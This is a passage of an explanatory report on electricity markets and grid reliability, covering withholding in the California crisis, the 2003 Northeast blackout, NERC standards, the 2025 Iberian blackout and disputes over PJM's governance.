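High prices alone do not prove withholding, because higher gas and permit costs and lost imports would have raised prices even if no owner had withheld supply. To separate the causes, Borenstein and colleagues calculated, for every hour from June 1998 to October 2000, the cost of running the last plant needed to meet demand if every owner ran all its profitable plants. They repeated each calculation 100 times with random plant breakdowns, then compared the result with the actual price.

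In June 2000 the estimated competitive price averaged $54, while the actual price averaged $120. In August the averages were $76 and $166. The table breaks down what buyers paid for power from June to October, in millions of dollars. It excludes nuclear power and other output that did not earn the market price. Competitive rents are the profits that cheaper plants earn even in a competitive market, because the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all.

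| | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power efficiently | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Competitive rents | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |
| Total paid | 2,041 | 8,977 | 100% |

Joskow and Kahn reached a similar conclusion with public data. They estimated a competitive price for August of $87 to $105, depending on the permit price they assumed, which is at least $61 below the actual price. Southern California Edison, which was paying these prices, commissioned their work. Borenstein and his co-authors held posts on the bodies that governed or monitored the market and had access to confidential data. The market-power row also includes anything else that raised prices above the competitive level, such as confusion or poor market rules, so 59% may overstate the effect of deliberate withholding.

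In the low-demand months from December to April, the same method showed almost no gap between price and cost, so it probably did not leave out a large expense. The researchers also found that sellers did not behave much worse in late summer 2000 than in earlier summers, after accounting for how much California needed the sellers' plants. Total demand was only 6% higher than a year before, but with fewer imports, demand on the state's own fossil-fuel plants rose from 5,690 to 10,007 megawatts. The plants' owners had been able to raise prices in tight hours from the start, and the dry year gave them many more such hours.

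### Were the idle plants broken?

To look for withholding directly, Joskow and Kahn examined 96 hours in June 2000 when prices were high enough for nearly every gas plant to make money. The large plants in southern California could produce 11,308 megawatts but averaged only 7,394. Reserves that the ISO wanted on standby could explain at most 1,326 megawatts of the 3,913-megawatt gap. The remaining 2,600 or so were nearly a quarter of the plants' capacity, about three times the share usually lost to breakdowns.

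When Joskow and Kahn counted only units running in the hour in question, the unexplained gap shrank to about 440 megawatts in June and disappeared in August. Most of the gap therefore came from units that were off, so the result depends heavily on whether those units could have run.

Hogan and Harvey (2001), in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*, challenged the inference. Joskow and Kahn (2001), in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, summarize their objections before answering them. Large steam units take hours to start, so owners have to commit them before knowing the price and may guess wrong. Old plants break down, and some had yearly emissions limits that made it sensible to save them for later. Hogan and Harvey gave the example of Alamitos 2, a unit that ran on 17 June and lost money once its start-up costs were included.

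Joskow and Kahn replied that this was the only such case among 660 in their June sample. If owners found demand so hard to predict, many more units should have run at a loss. They accepted the point about emission limits and confined that paper's withholding analysis to June, when owners had little reason yet to save their permitted hours. They also conceded that they could not prove any particular unit was fit to run. Operators have some discretion over when a leak or vibration justifies a shutdown, and under California's rules owners paid no penalty for declaring a plant unavailable.

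*A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant's Generating Plant Outages in California* (Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki, 2005) modeled how likely a plant is to fail given how hard it has been running. Because Mirant's plants ran harder during the crisis, the model predicted more breakdowns than usual, but the plants broke down significantly less than predicted. This is good evidence in Mirant's favor, though it has little bearing on the main charge. Mirant's plants were in northern California, where Joskow and Kahn had already found that standby reserves could account for the gap. The unexplained gap was in the south, at plants belonging to AES, Dynegy and Reliant.

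Another objection is to judging prices against running costs. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* argued that prices equal to running costs would never pay for a new plant, since even the most expensive generator has to recover what it cost to build. That is correct and is a reason to let prices rise when every plant is running, but it does not explain why so many plants stood idle while prices were far above their running costs.

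The evidence that prices were well above competitive levels is therefore strong, but the evidence against particular companies is weaker because outsiders could not inspect the plants.

### Owners with promises to keep

Duke, the fourth large owner in the south, had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance. In the same June hours, its plants across the state produced 97% of their capacity, while Reliant's produced 66% and Dynegy's 53%. Duke owned the same kind of plant and operated under the same market rules, and the formula above predicts this difference. But Duke is only one company, and its plants may have been in better condition.

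Joskow and Kahn argue that a contract restrains withholding only if it commits someone to deliver a fixed quantity at a fixed price. Hogan and Harvey pointed out that AES had the most forward sales and also high outage rates. But AES had in effect rented its plants to Williams, a trading company that decided how much they produced and gained when prices rose.

*Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) simulated prices in California, New England and PJM under both perfect competition and a model in which large companies hold back output to raise prices. Many sellers in New England and PJM also had to supply retail customers, or had signed long-term contracts with companies that did. The simulations matched actual performance only when they included these commitments. Without them, simulated prices were vastly higher than the real ones,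 and inefficient production in the simulations added more than 45% to costs.

New England is an especially useful comparison because its utilities had sold most of their plants, so separation there went about as far as in California. But buyers there could sign long-term contracts, and the region had no comparable crisis. This suggests that contracts helped prevent a crisis but doesn't prove it, because New England also had no comparable loss of imports. The simulations also assume that companies respond to commitments as theory predicts, though Duke's behavior gives some support for that.

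Supply arrangements between related companies do not always protect customers. MacKay and Mercadal studied the longer-run effects of American electricity restructuring and found that wholesale prices rose after deregulation, and that purchases between affiliated companies appeared to drive the increase. A commitment to sell at a fixed price discourages sellers from withholding supply, but it does not protect customers if that price is too high.

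### How much of the blackouts to blame on separation

The published percentages divide the cost of power. They cannot be applied to the blackouts, which happened only because several things went wrong together.

The drought, the gas prices and the lack of new plants would have hurt integrated utilities too. Under the same price freeze, they would have lost money in August 2000, when even the competitive price was above $60. Their losses would have been much smaller, because they would have paid for fuel at their own plants instead of buying the output at the market price. They would also have had no reason to idle those plants.

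Selling the plants was therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for withholding on the scale that the studies describe. If the utilities had sold the plants along with contracts to buy back most of their output for several years, the new owners would have been in Duke's position. England and Wales did something similar in 1990, when the government put contracts in place between the generators and the regional companies before selling them. California's near-ban on contracts looks like a larger mistake than the sales, since contracts could have served the same purpose as common ownership.

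High wholesale prices led to blackouts mainly because retail prices were frozen. In summer 2000, power companies used their market power to charge the utilities billions of dollars more, but this caused few involuntary power cuts. By January 2001 the utilities could not pay, and some suppliers may have declined to sell for that reason. Either long-term contracts or permission to raise retail prices would have prevented most of the utilities' losses. Higher retail prices would also have given customers a reason to use less power, which would have made withholding supply less profitable.

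## The blackout of 14 August 2003 and the dispute over whether restructuring caused it

On 14 August 2003, grid operators in Ohio didn't know they needed to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid, as California's operator had done two years earlier in case it lost another plant. A failure that began around Cleveland and Akron spread through eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some American customers waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost in the United States run from $4 billion to $10 billion.

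The American and Canadian governments set up a joint inquiry the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure almost minute by minute. The region had enough power plants that day, so the failure was in operating security rather than resource adequacy.

### A weak spot around Cleveland

FirstEnergy, a group that owned utilities in Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ran the grid in northern Ohio from its own control room. Under the industry's rules, a grid must always be able to withstand the loss of its most important line or plant. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand another.

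The day was hot but not extreme, and FirstEnergy's demand in Ohio peaked at 12,165 megawatts, about 1,100 below its record. The Cleveland–Akron area used roughly 6,700 megawatts and generated only 3,000. An area that imports that much power needs local equipment to supply reactive power, which keeps voltage from dropping and cannot travel far. Air conditioners use a lot of reactive power. FirstEnergy had taken four or five capacitor banks, which supply it, out of service for inspections, which utilities normally do in cooler months.

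At 13:31 an operator at Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt unit on Lake Erie, tried to increase its reactive power output. The unit exceeded its limit and its protection system shut it down. The shutdown left the area more dependent on imports, but the grid still met reliability rules. According to the Task Force's modeling, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures at 15:05, including the one that happened next.

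### Two control rooms without current information

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled soon after 14:14. Nothing warned the operators of the failure, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The server running the software failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, and at times screens took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. When IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, the alarms did not come back, and the staff did not ask the control room whether they had.

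At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, phoned FirstEnergy to say that Star–South Canton, a line linking the two companies' systems, had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm to match the call and dismissed it.

FirstEnergy also had a regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). MISO now runs a power market across its region, but at that time it oversaw 37 control areas that other organizations operated. It relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate flows and voltages throughout it. If the model includes a line that is out of service, the measurements don't match the model and the program cannot find a solution.

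MISO's grid-monitoring program first failed at about 12:15 because of a line in Indiana. An analyst fixed the error but forgot to switch the program's five-minute timer back on before going to lunch. MISO noticed at about 14:40 that the timer was off, but the program failed again because a line in southern Ohio had hit a tree at 14:02. That line was in the territory of PJM, the neighboring coordinator, and MISO received no automatic updates about it. MISO phoned PJM at about 15:30 to check. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

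### Three trees and a cascade

Power lines sag as they heat up, and their owners build them high enough to allow for this. In 36 minutes FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines that touched trees while carrying loads within their emergency ratings. Sagging may have contributed, but the Task Force concluded that the trees had grown into space the company should have kept clear.

| Line | Time lost | Load as a share of emergency rating | Evidence of a tree |
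|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | Burn marks almost 36 feet up a trunk |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | A tree-trimming crew nearby saw the contact |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | Charred limbs, after three earlier trips and reconnections |

Each line failure pushed power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82% of its normal rating to 120%. AEP and PJM began arranging to cancel 350 megawatts of power trades to relieve it, but those trades hardly used the line. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland would have helped much. The Task Force modeled cutting off 500 and 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 and found that this would have kept Sammis–Star, another major line, in service. Even the larger cut was under 2% of the 61,800 megawatts lost in the blackout.

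FirstEnergy's operators did not begin to understand their situation until about 15:45. By then smaller lines were failing under the extra load. Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57, and protective relays then disconnected lines and plants faster than anyone could respond. Lines across northern Ohio tripped within about three minutes. Connections in Michigan and Pennsylvania followed, and at 16:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The Northeast then split into several islands, most of which could not match their generation to their demand and blacked out.

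The Task Force sorted the causes of the initial failure in Ohio into four groups:

1. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how close the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage collapse. FirstEnergy let voltage fall to 90% of its nominal level, while most of its neighbors set the floor at 95%.
2. FirstEnergy's operators did not recognize that the grid was deteriorating.
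3. FirstEnergy did not control the trees under its lines.
4. MISO and PJM did not provide effective help in real time.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, identified seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four, MISO committed two, and the seventh was a failure by MISO and PJM to agree on procedures for problems near their common boundary.

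### How separated FirstEnergy was

FirstEnergy was only partly restructured. Federal orders required it, like other utilities that owned both power plants and transmission lines, to run the two businesses separately. Ohio had opened retail supply to competition in 2001, and the company held its high-voltage lines in a subsidiary, American Transmission Systems. But the same parent still controlled Eastlake 5, the lines that failed and the local wires. That afternoon its control room operators were asking power plants for voltage support, much as those at an integrated utility would.

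FirstEnergy had also not signed the agreement under which transmission owners gave MISO authority over their lines, so MISO was its coordinator but lacked the power that the role required. The blackout began in a company that had not sold its plants, on lines that remained a regulated monopoly.

### Did power trading overload the lines?

Some critics blamed competition for filling the grid with long-distance sales that it was not built to carry. Trade had grown, with investor-owned utilities buying 37.3% of their energy from others in 2002, up from 17.8% in 1989. Peak demand rose by 26% between 1986 and 2002, while transmission capacity grew little beyond the connections to new power plants.

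The Task Force used records of the day's trades to work out who was using the lines. Just before the first line failed, power passing through between other companies made up 10% of the load on the Cleveland–Akron lines, with the highest share, 18%, on Star–South Canton. By 15:42 it was down to 4% on Sammis–Star, so canceling every such trade would have removed only 59 megawatts. Most of the power was going to FirstEnergy's own customers. This is convincing evidence that trading did not start the blackout, although the Task Force found that the pattern of flows across the region did affect where and how fast the cascade spread.

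Separation could also have weakened voltage support. A plant may have to produce less real power to supply more reactive power, so an owner paid only for real power has a reason to limit reactive output. *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, 2006) reports that the investigation found some contracts omitted voltage support or covered it poorly. But the Task Force ruled out low reactive output from independent plants as a direct cause of the blackout.

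The Task Force concluded that restructuring had not caused the blackout. Its evidence on power flows was strong, but it acknowledged that heavier use of a grid with little new investment was probably putting more stress on equipment and operators, and that it had not been able to study this thoroughly. It also wrote that changes in the industry had altered incentives and responsibilities so much that voluntary reliability rules no longer worked well enough. In Recommendation 12, it asked the two governments to commission an independent study of restructuring, competition and reliability.

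### Ten papers and no verdict

The governments invited ten papers from engineers, grid operators, an academic and advocacy groups, and held workshops in Washington and Toronto. When they published the results in July 2006, they declined to take a position beyond the policies already in force. The experts debated the question, but nobody measured reliability before and after restructuring.

Jack Casazza, Frank Delea and George Loehr, of the group Power Engineers Supporting Truth, called deregulation and restructuring the "ultimate root cause" of the blackout. They argued that companies that had once coordinated now competed, and had cut spending and staff. They also said that executives without engineering knowledge had replaced those who had it, and that the industry had forgotten the lessons of earlier blackouts. In their view, more companies and more rules had made every decision harder,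 while NERC was diluting its standards. They did not expect a new law to help, because they thought reliability depended on people.

Some of the investigators' findings fit this account. FirstEnergy's operators were poorly trained for emergencies, and the company had made no major update to its control software since 1998. Its predecessor, Ohio Edison, used a voltage floor of 95% from 1994 to 1997, and FirstEnergy later used 90%. FirstEnergy may have lowered its standards in response to competition, but AEP and PJM operated under the same federal reforms and still used 95%, and the 1997 merger that created FirstEnergy could equally explain the change.

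The trees suggest a problem older than restructuring. Under the Star–South Canton line, investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the cleared strip. It must have started growing around 1989, before Congress opened up wholesale competition in 1992. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, so its crews should have had at least two chances to remove the tree. This is only one tree, but consultants who studied FirstEnergy's trimming for the Task Force also judged it average for the industry, and they considered that average inadequate. The inquiry did not compare FirstEnergy's staffing levels and tree budgets before and after restructuring, which would be needed to test the claim about cuts.

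José Delgado ran American Transmission Company, which owns lines in Wisconsin but no power plants. He argued that the old system had balanced a utility's obligations against its rights, and that competition upset this balance before anyone had settled who would be responsible for reliability.

Responsibility for the trees and the alarms was clear, because NERC's rules made each control area's operator primarily responsible for its own grid, and in northern Ohio that was FirstEnergy. Delgado's argument fits the regional coordinators much better. AEP answered to PJM and FirstEnergy to MISO, and the border between the two coordinators included 18 connections between control areas. Neither coordinator had a procedure for when one saw a problem on the other's side. The Task Force held that MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to act even without a signed agreement, which shows how unclear MISO's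 authority was.

This confusion may have mattered. After the first line was lost, a coordinator with working tools and clear authority would have had 26 minutes before the second was lost and about an hour before Sammis–Star tripped, which could have been enough time to order load shedding. But restructuring did not require this arrangement. In New York and New England, where utilities had sold most of their plants, the coordinator also operated the grid, so there were fewer boundaries to manage, whereas the Midwest had added a coordinator but left the old control rooms in charge.

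Phillip Harris, who ran PJM and so had a stake in defending markets, replied that the same factors had caused other major blackouts, many of them before 1992. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of Task Force Recommendations* (2006) supports him, describing the causes in 2003 as "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. The 1965 Northeast blackout happened when integrated utilities dominated the industry.

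Harris's argument refutes the idea that only a restructured industry could have a blackout like this one, but it doesn't show that restructuring left the risk unchanged. If competition had led companies to trim fewer trees, blackouts could have become more likely while still starting with a tree, a familiar cause. Settling the question would require comparing how often such blackouts happen under each system, and there have been too few for that.

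The other papers fell between these positions. John Hughes, representing large industrial customers, thought competition would eventually improve reliability but worried about the transition period before safeguards were in place. MISO illustrates his concern, since it considered its state estimator still under development when the blackout happened. Robert Thomas of Cornell pointed out that reliability is partly a public good, which markets alone will not supply efficiently.

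The geography of the blackout supports Thomas. FirstEnergy's whole Ohio control area carried about 12,200 megawatts, so at least four-fifths of the lost load was elsewhere. FirstEnergy would not have been responsible for those losses however it had divided its businesses. An integrated FirstEnergy would also have had the same reason to skimp on tree trimming, which earns a regulated utility no return. Separation therefore seems to have had less to do with the untrimmed trees than with the confusion over who could give orders.

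### From voluntary rules to fines

David Nevius and Ellen Vancko of NERC argued that the grid could run reliably under any demands if companies followed NERC's rules. In 2003, companies could break those rules without penalty. The industry had founded NERC in 1968 in response to the 1965 blackout. Ten regional councils owned and funded it, and their members were mostly the companies NERC oversaw. Members voted on the standards, none of which covered keeping trees away from power lines, and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. A company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem.

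Integrated utilities had some reason to go along with this system, since each depended on its neighbors for help in an emergency and rarely competed with them. Independent generators and traders had less reason to. The Task Force made 46 recommendations and considered the most important to be that Congress make the standards mandatory.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) already required "good utility practice" in its standard terms for transmission service, and in April 2004, while Congress debated, it announced that this included following NERC's standards. The Energy Policy Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 8 August 2005, directed FERC to certify a single organization to write and enforce reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it in July 2006. Canadian provinces adopted the standards under their own laws,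 and some, including Ontario, had already made NERC's rules binding.

The first standards became enforceable in the United States in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. They included a tree standard for lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and for some lower-voltage lines that matter to the wider grid. Owners must keep trees a minimum distance from the wires, and a later revision also requires them to inspect every covered line at least once a year. A company can break the rule without causing an outage. NERC has since used the same process to write standards for protecting power plants against cold.

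British distributors pay for the minutes their customers are without power, and the regulator lets them decide how often to trim trees. That works for local wires because they fail often enough that neglect leads to penalties. It would have worked badly for the lines in Ohio, which had no known sustained outages from trees in 2001, 2002 or the part of 2003 before the blackout. If FirstEnergy had been charged only for outages, its overgrown trees would have cost it nothing until they helped cause the blackout. For failures this rare and this large, it makes more sense to penalize utilities for overgrown trees, whether or not the trees have caused an outage.

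Evidence that the tree standard works is limited. The rule took effect nationwide at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison, and the clean record of the Ohio lines shows that a low count of tree outages can hide a serious risk. Inspections can also miss the danger. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, and its notes from spring 2003 listed fewer problems than in earlier years, but the Task Force concluded that people in aircraft could not reliably judge the gap between a tree and a wire.

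In the two decades after the 2003 blackout, no other blackout in North America was as large. That is encouraging, but 38 years separated the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, so a long gap could be luck.

The standards did not end monitoring failures. In September 2011 the loss of one transmission line in Arizona set off a cascade that cut power to about 2.7 million customers there, in southern California and in Mexico. Federal investigators found that the operators had planned poorly and could not see enough of their neighbors' grids. Arizona Public Service, whose line failed first, was a vertically integrated utility.

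## Independent system operators after 2003: coordinating firms they do not own

After the 2003 blackout, companies could be fined for breaking reliability rules, which gave the rules some force. Regional operators such as MISO, which had monitored Ohio's grid without clear authority over it, also gained firmer powers. Independent operators now run the grids that serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand. They still own no plants or lines, so they depend on other companies to carry out every safeguard they want.

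### From power pools to independent operators

Utilities coordinated with one another long before anyone proposed to break them up. PJM began in 1927, when three utilities serving Pennsylvania and New Jersey formed a power pool (FERC, 2026). Members of a pool kept their own plants but shared reserves. Suppose five utilities each have a largest plant of 800 megawatts. Alone, each needs 800 megawatts in reserve to cover the loss of that plant, for a total of 4,000. If lines with enough capacity connect them and only one plant fails at a time, 800 megawatts can protect all five.

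In Order 888 (1996), FERC encouraged pools to hand control of their lines to operators with no financial interest in the companies that traded power. PJM became an ISO that year and began setting prices by location in 1997. In Order 2000 (December 1999), FERC asked utilities that owned transmission lines to join an RTO or explain why they would not. An RTO had to be independent of the companies in its market, cover a large enough region, control the lines within it and have exclusive authority over short-term reliability. FERC did not make membership compulsory, so a utility can threaten to leave.

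### What an operator does in a day

On the day before, the operator forecasts demand for each hour and collects offers from plant owners, who state a price and how much they can produce. A computer then chooses the cheapest set of plants that passes two tests:

total output = total demand

flow on each line after the loss of any one line or plant ≤ that line's emergency rating

A hypothetical city needs 1,000 megawatts. Two identical lines, each with an emergency rating of 600 megawatts, connect it to plants that produce power for $30 per megawatt-hour. A plant inside the city costs $80. Together the lines could carry all 1,000 megawatts, but if one failed, the other would overload. The operator therefore limits imports to 600 megawatts and runs the city plant at 400, which costs $20,000 an hour more than importing all the power.

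An integrated utility followed the same safety rule, but its dispatcher told the company's own plant to start, and the company counted the fuel among its costs. An independent operator has to pay the city plant's owner. Nobody else can supply those 400 megawatts, so the owner could demand almost any price. Operators therefore need rules that cap what such a plant may charge.

The operator must also pay plant owners to hold capacity in reserve. Suppose a plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and the market price is $60. If the operator wants 100 megawatts of it idle in case another plant fails, the owner gives up $2,000 an hour in profit and will expect at least that much in return. The operator must also penalize an owner who takes the money and then fails to supply the power when called on. An integrated utility did not need such payments between firms, because the same company lost the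 sale and gained the protection.

During the day, the operator sends plants new output targets, typically every five minutes. If demand still exceeds supply, it tells each local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility's staff or switches disconnect customers. An integrated utility could make and carry out that decision in one control room. FirstEnergy could have done so in 2003 but did not.

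The operator has least control over planning. An integrated utility that expected a shortage could ask its state commission for permission to build a plant. PJM can forecast a shortage, pay for capacity and tell transmission owners which lines the region needs, but it cannot build anything. In November 2026 it proposed cutting the time it takes to study new plants and data centers from two years to 12 months. Its spokesman said speed was the part its planning could influence, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. A data center trade group had warned that combining the studies might lengthen delays.

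Operators also depend on information from others. PJM expects 32 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, of which 30 would come mainly from data centers, but developers sometimes announce projects they never build. Pennsylvania legislators have advanced a bill to keep speculative projects from distorting demand forecasts, according to WPSU's *Pa. House panel passes proposals on data center costs, utility company profits*.

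Wagner Unit 4, a 397-megawatt plant in Maryland, shows how little control an operator can have over a plant it needs. An environmental agreement limits the unit to 438 hours a year on fuel oil, and in August 2026 PJM estimated that the unit had used them all. PJM could not get the limit changed, so the US energy secretary issued three emergency orders that year to let the unit run longer, as The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports. An integrated utility would have faced the same limit but could have planned a replacement itself.

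### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. Unlike an American ISO, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, owns the high-voltage lines, but it relies on other companies' power plants to help control voltage.

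In Ohio in 2003, heavily loaded lines pulled voltage down. Lightly loaded lines push it up because they produce more reactive power than they use. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can absorb the excess. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains what went wrong in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

Late in the morning, power flows across the Spanish and French grids began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations with measures agreed in advance, which reduced the load on some lines and raised voltage, though it stayed within limits. They had also disconnected some of the reactors that hold voltage down, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest on manually and ran out of time.

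Plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more in five provinces one second later. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more plants. Automatic load shedding did not stop the collapse, because cutting off customers reduces the load on lines, which raises voltage further. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

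Several parties had duties that affected voltage:

| Party | Rule in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional plants | Meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time | Some missed it |
| Wind and solar plants with a fixed power factor | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | They absorbed less as their output fell |
| All generators | Set protection systems to the required levels | Many settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |
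| Red Eléctrica | Keep the 400-kilovolt grid within its voltage limits | It had too little absorption available at the critical moment |

The rule for conventional plants did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and a plant paid no penalty for missing its target. A plant could miss its target a quarter of the time and still comply, whereas the whole cascade took about 90 seconds.

The rule for wind and solar plants could make high voltage worse even when everyone obeyed it. Under the rule, a solar farm that absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power while producing 500 megawatts absorbs only 20 once its output falls to 100 megawatts. The 80 megavars it no longer absorbs push voltage up, and the farm does nothing to bring it back down.

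Spain also let voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. The higher limit left little room before protection systems disconnected generators.

The Spanish government's inquiry also found that several causes had acted together, according to the summary in WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. Presenting the findings in June 2025, Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, said that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants able to control voltage. She also said that several of the plants it did schedule had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, even though they were paid for this service. So the plants lost nothing if they performed it badly.

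Red Eléctrica replied that it had scheduled enough plants and that the blackout would not have happened if those plants had followed the rules. The large utilities blamed the operator's scheduling and said that their plants had met their obligations. Other industry associations said that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to help control voltage (Strategic Energy, 2025).

The European panel's evidence partly supports both sides. Some conventional plants missed their targets, although the panel allowed that they might have had exemptions. But Red Eléctrica's reactors were too slow to switch, and the rules it worked under did not require plants to respond quickly. The panel did not assign liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists the panel's 49 members, who included an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator but nobody from a power company.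 Grid-company experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel.

The blackout revived doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable power and its plan to close its nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control rather than renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). But the two were connected, because renewables had become a large part of the supply while the rules kept them from controlling voltage.

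Separation explains part of this failure. An integrated company could have ordered its own plants to absorb more reactive power and disciplined managers who did not comply. Spain could have got much the same result with a separate operator by making plants pay when they missed their targets. Common ownership would not have made the reactors switch faster or lowered the voltage limit.

### Who writes PJM's rules

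If an operator can act only through rules, it matters who approves them. At PJM, many of the approvers are companies that the rules govern.

PJM has hundreds of members, including owners of power plants and transmission lines, local utilities and large customers, who sort themselves into five sectors. Each sector's support for a proposal is scored from 0 to 1, and a major proposal needs a total above 3.335, as Altenburg explains in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (2026). Any two sectors that are united against a proposal can therefore block it, even if most members want it, because the other three sectors can contribute at most 3 points.

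The members' votes matter because PJM needs them to use the easier of two legal routes for changing many of its rules. Under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, PJM has to show that its proposal is "just and reasonable", and FERC must then generally accept it even if the commissioners prefer another option. Under Section 206, anyone can ask for a change but must first prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable, and FERC then chooses the replacement. PJM's board can use Section 205 alone on reliability matters, but it needs the members' approval to use it for transmission planning, cost allocation and the energy market (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*, 2026). Without that approval, it has to use Section 206.

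The members also elect the board, whose nine voting managers serve three-year terms. In 2025 the members declined to re-elect two managers, including the chair, Mark Takahashi. David LaCerte, a FERC commissioner, said that "players should not be able to fire the referees". The vote shows that the threat of removal is real, but not how often it has led managers to avoid a decision.

Members can also threaten to leave. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has threatened to take his state out of PJM, and American Electric Power, an Ohio-based utility, has said it might leave too. FERC lets transmission owners that join an RTO earn an extra 0.5% return, which customers pay for. State legislators have proposed requiring investor-owned transmission companies to belong to an RTO, which would give the state grounds to ask FERC to end the bonus. The bill's sponsor says New Jersey saved customers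 about $20 million a year this way. Such a law would not keep a company in PJM if it could join a different RTO.

State governments have the opposite complaint, because they answer to voters for reliability and bills but cannot vote in PJM. OPSI (2026), the organization of state utility regulators in the region, asked for the same right to put proposals before FERC that PJM and the transmission owners have.

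### The 2026 conference and the members' vote

FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on 23 July 2026, a week after a capacity auction had again fallen short. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on reforms and said FERC would impose its own if they did not. Peter Lake, a White House official who had chaired the Texas utility commission after the freeze of 2021, blamed that disaster on the same kind of governance. He said the operators in Texas and the Midwest now let members voice their views but not veto decisions.

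*PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes eight reforms that PJM's managers proposed in August. Federal mediators began talks in September, and on 30 September the members voted on plans from PJM, consumer advocates and a group of members. Only the member group's plan passed. The members approved its legal wording on 18 November, according to Willis's *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians’ Hands on the Grid*, a post that favors the members' side.

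| | Before the vote | PJM's proposal | Members' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member votes | Can block some PJM filings | Advisory | Can still block some filings |
| Length of board terms | 3 years | 9 years | 4 years, at most three terms |
| State proposals on resource adequacy | No right to file with FERC | Filed if a simple majority of members agrees | Filed if two-thirds of members agree |
| State votes on the committee that nominates managers | None | More than one | One |

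Shapiro called the members' rules "self-serving". State regulators and governors had told the board before the September vote that they would oppose the plan at FERC. Willis replies that companies with billions invested in the grid should have a large say in running it, and that the plan gives the states more influence than they had. Investors have a legitimate interest in rules they cannot easily escape once they have built a plant. But a state would need the consent of two-thirds of the members to file a proposal that might cost the members money.

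Member voting does not explain all of PJM's delays. At the FERC conference, PJM admitted that it had not followed its own requirement for an annual work plan or enforced priorities among issues, according to Mondaq's *FERC Holds Conference to Consider Major PJM Governance Reforms* (2026). PJM's board can act quickly on capacity, however. It announced an emergency purchase of new capacity on 27 July 2026, and PJM filed the plan with FERC four days later. FERC then suspended the plan for five months, partly because it had doubts about the charges that PJM wanted to impose on departing transmission owners, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

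Members have more power over transmission planning, and attempts to reduce it have failed. Participants in a 2009–2011 review discussed changing the filing rights but never agreed. More recently, transmission owners proposed letting PJM make planning decisions without the members' approval. FERC rejected the proposal over a single amendment, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in June 2026, according to *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid, 2026).

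PJM's managers wanted more independence from the companies they oversee, but they needed those companies' votes to get it. A larger change is therefore most likely to come from FERC. Peskoe (2026) argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* that FERC's authority over transmission lets it reassign filing rights and change the nominating committee. But if FERC takes power from transmission owners, they will have more reason to leave PJM.

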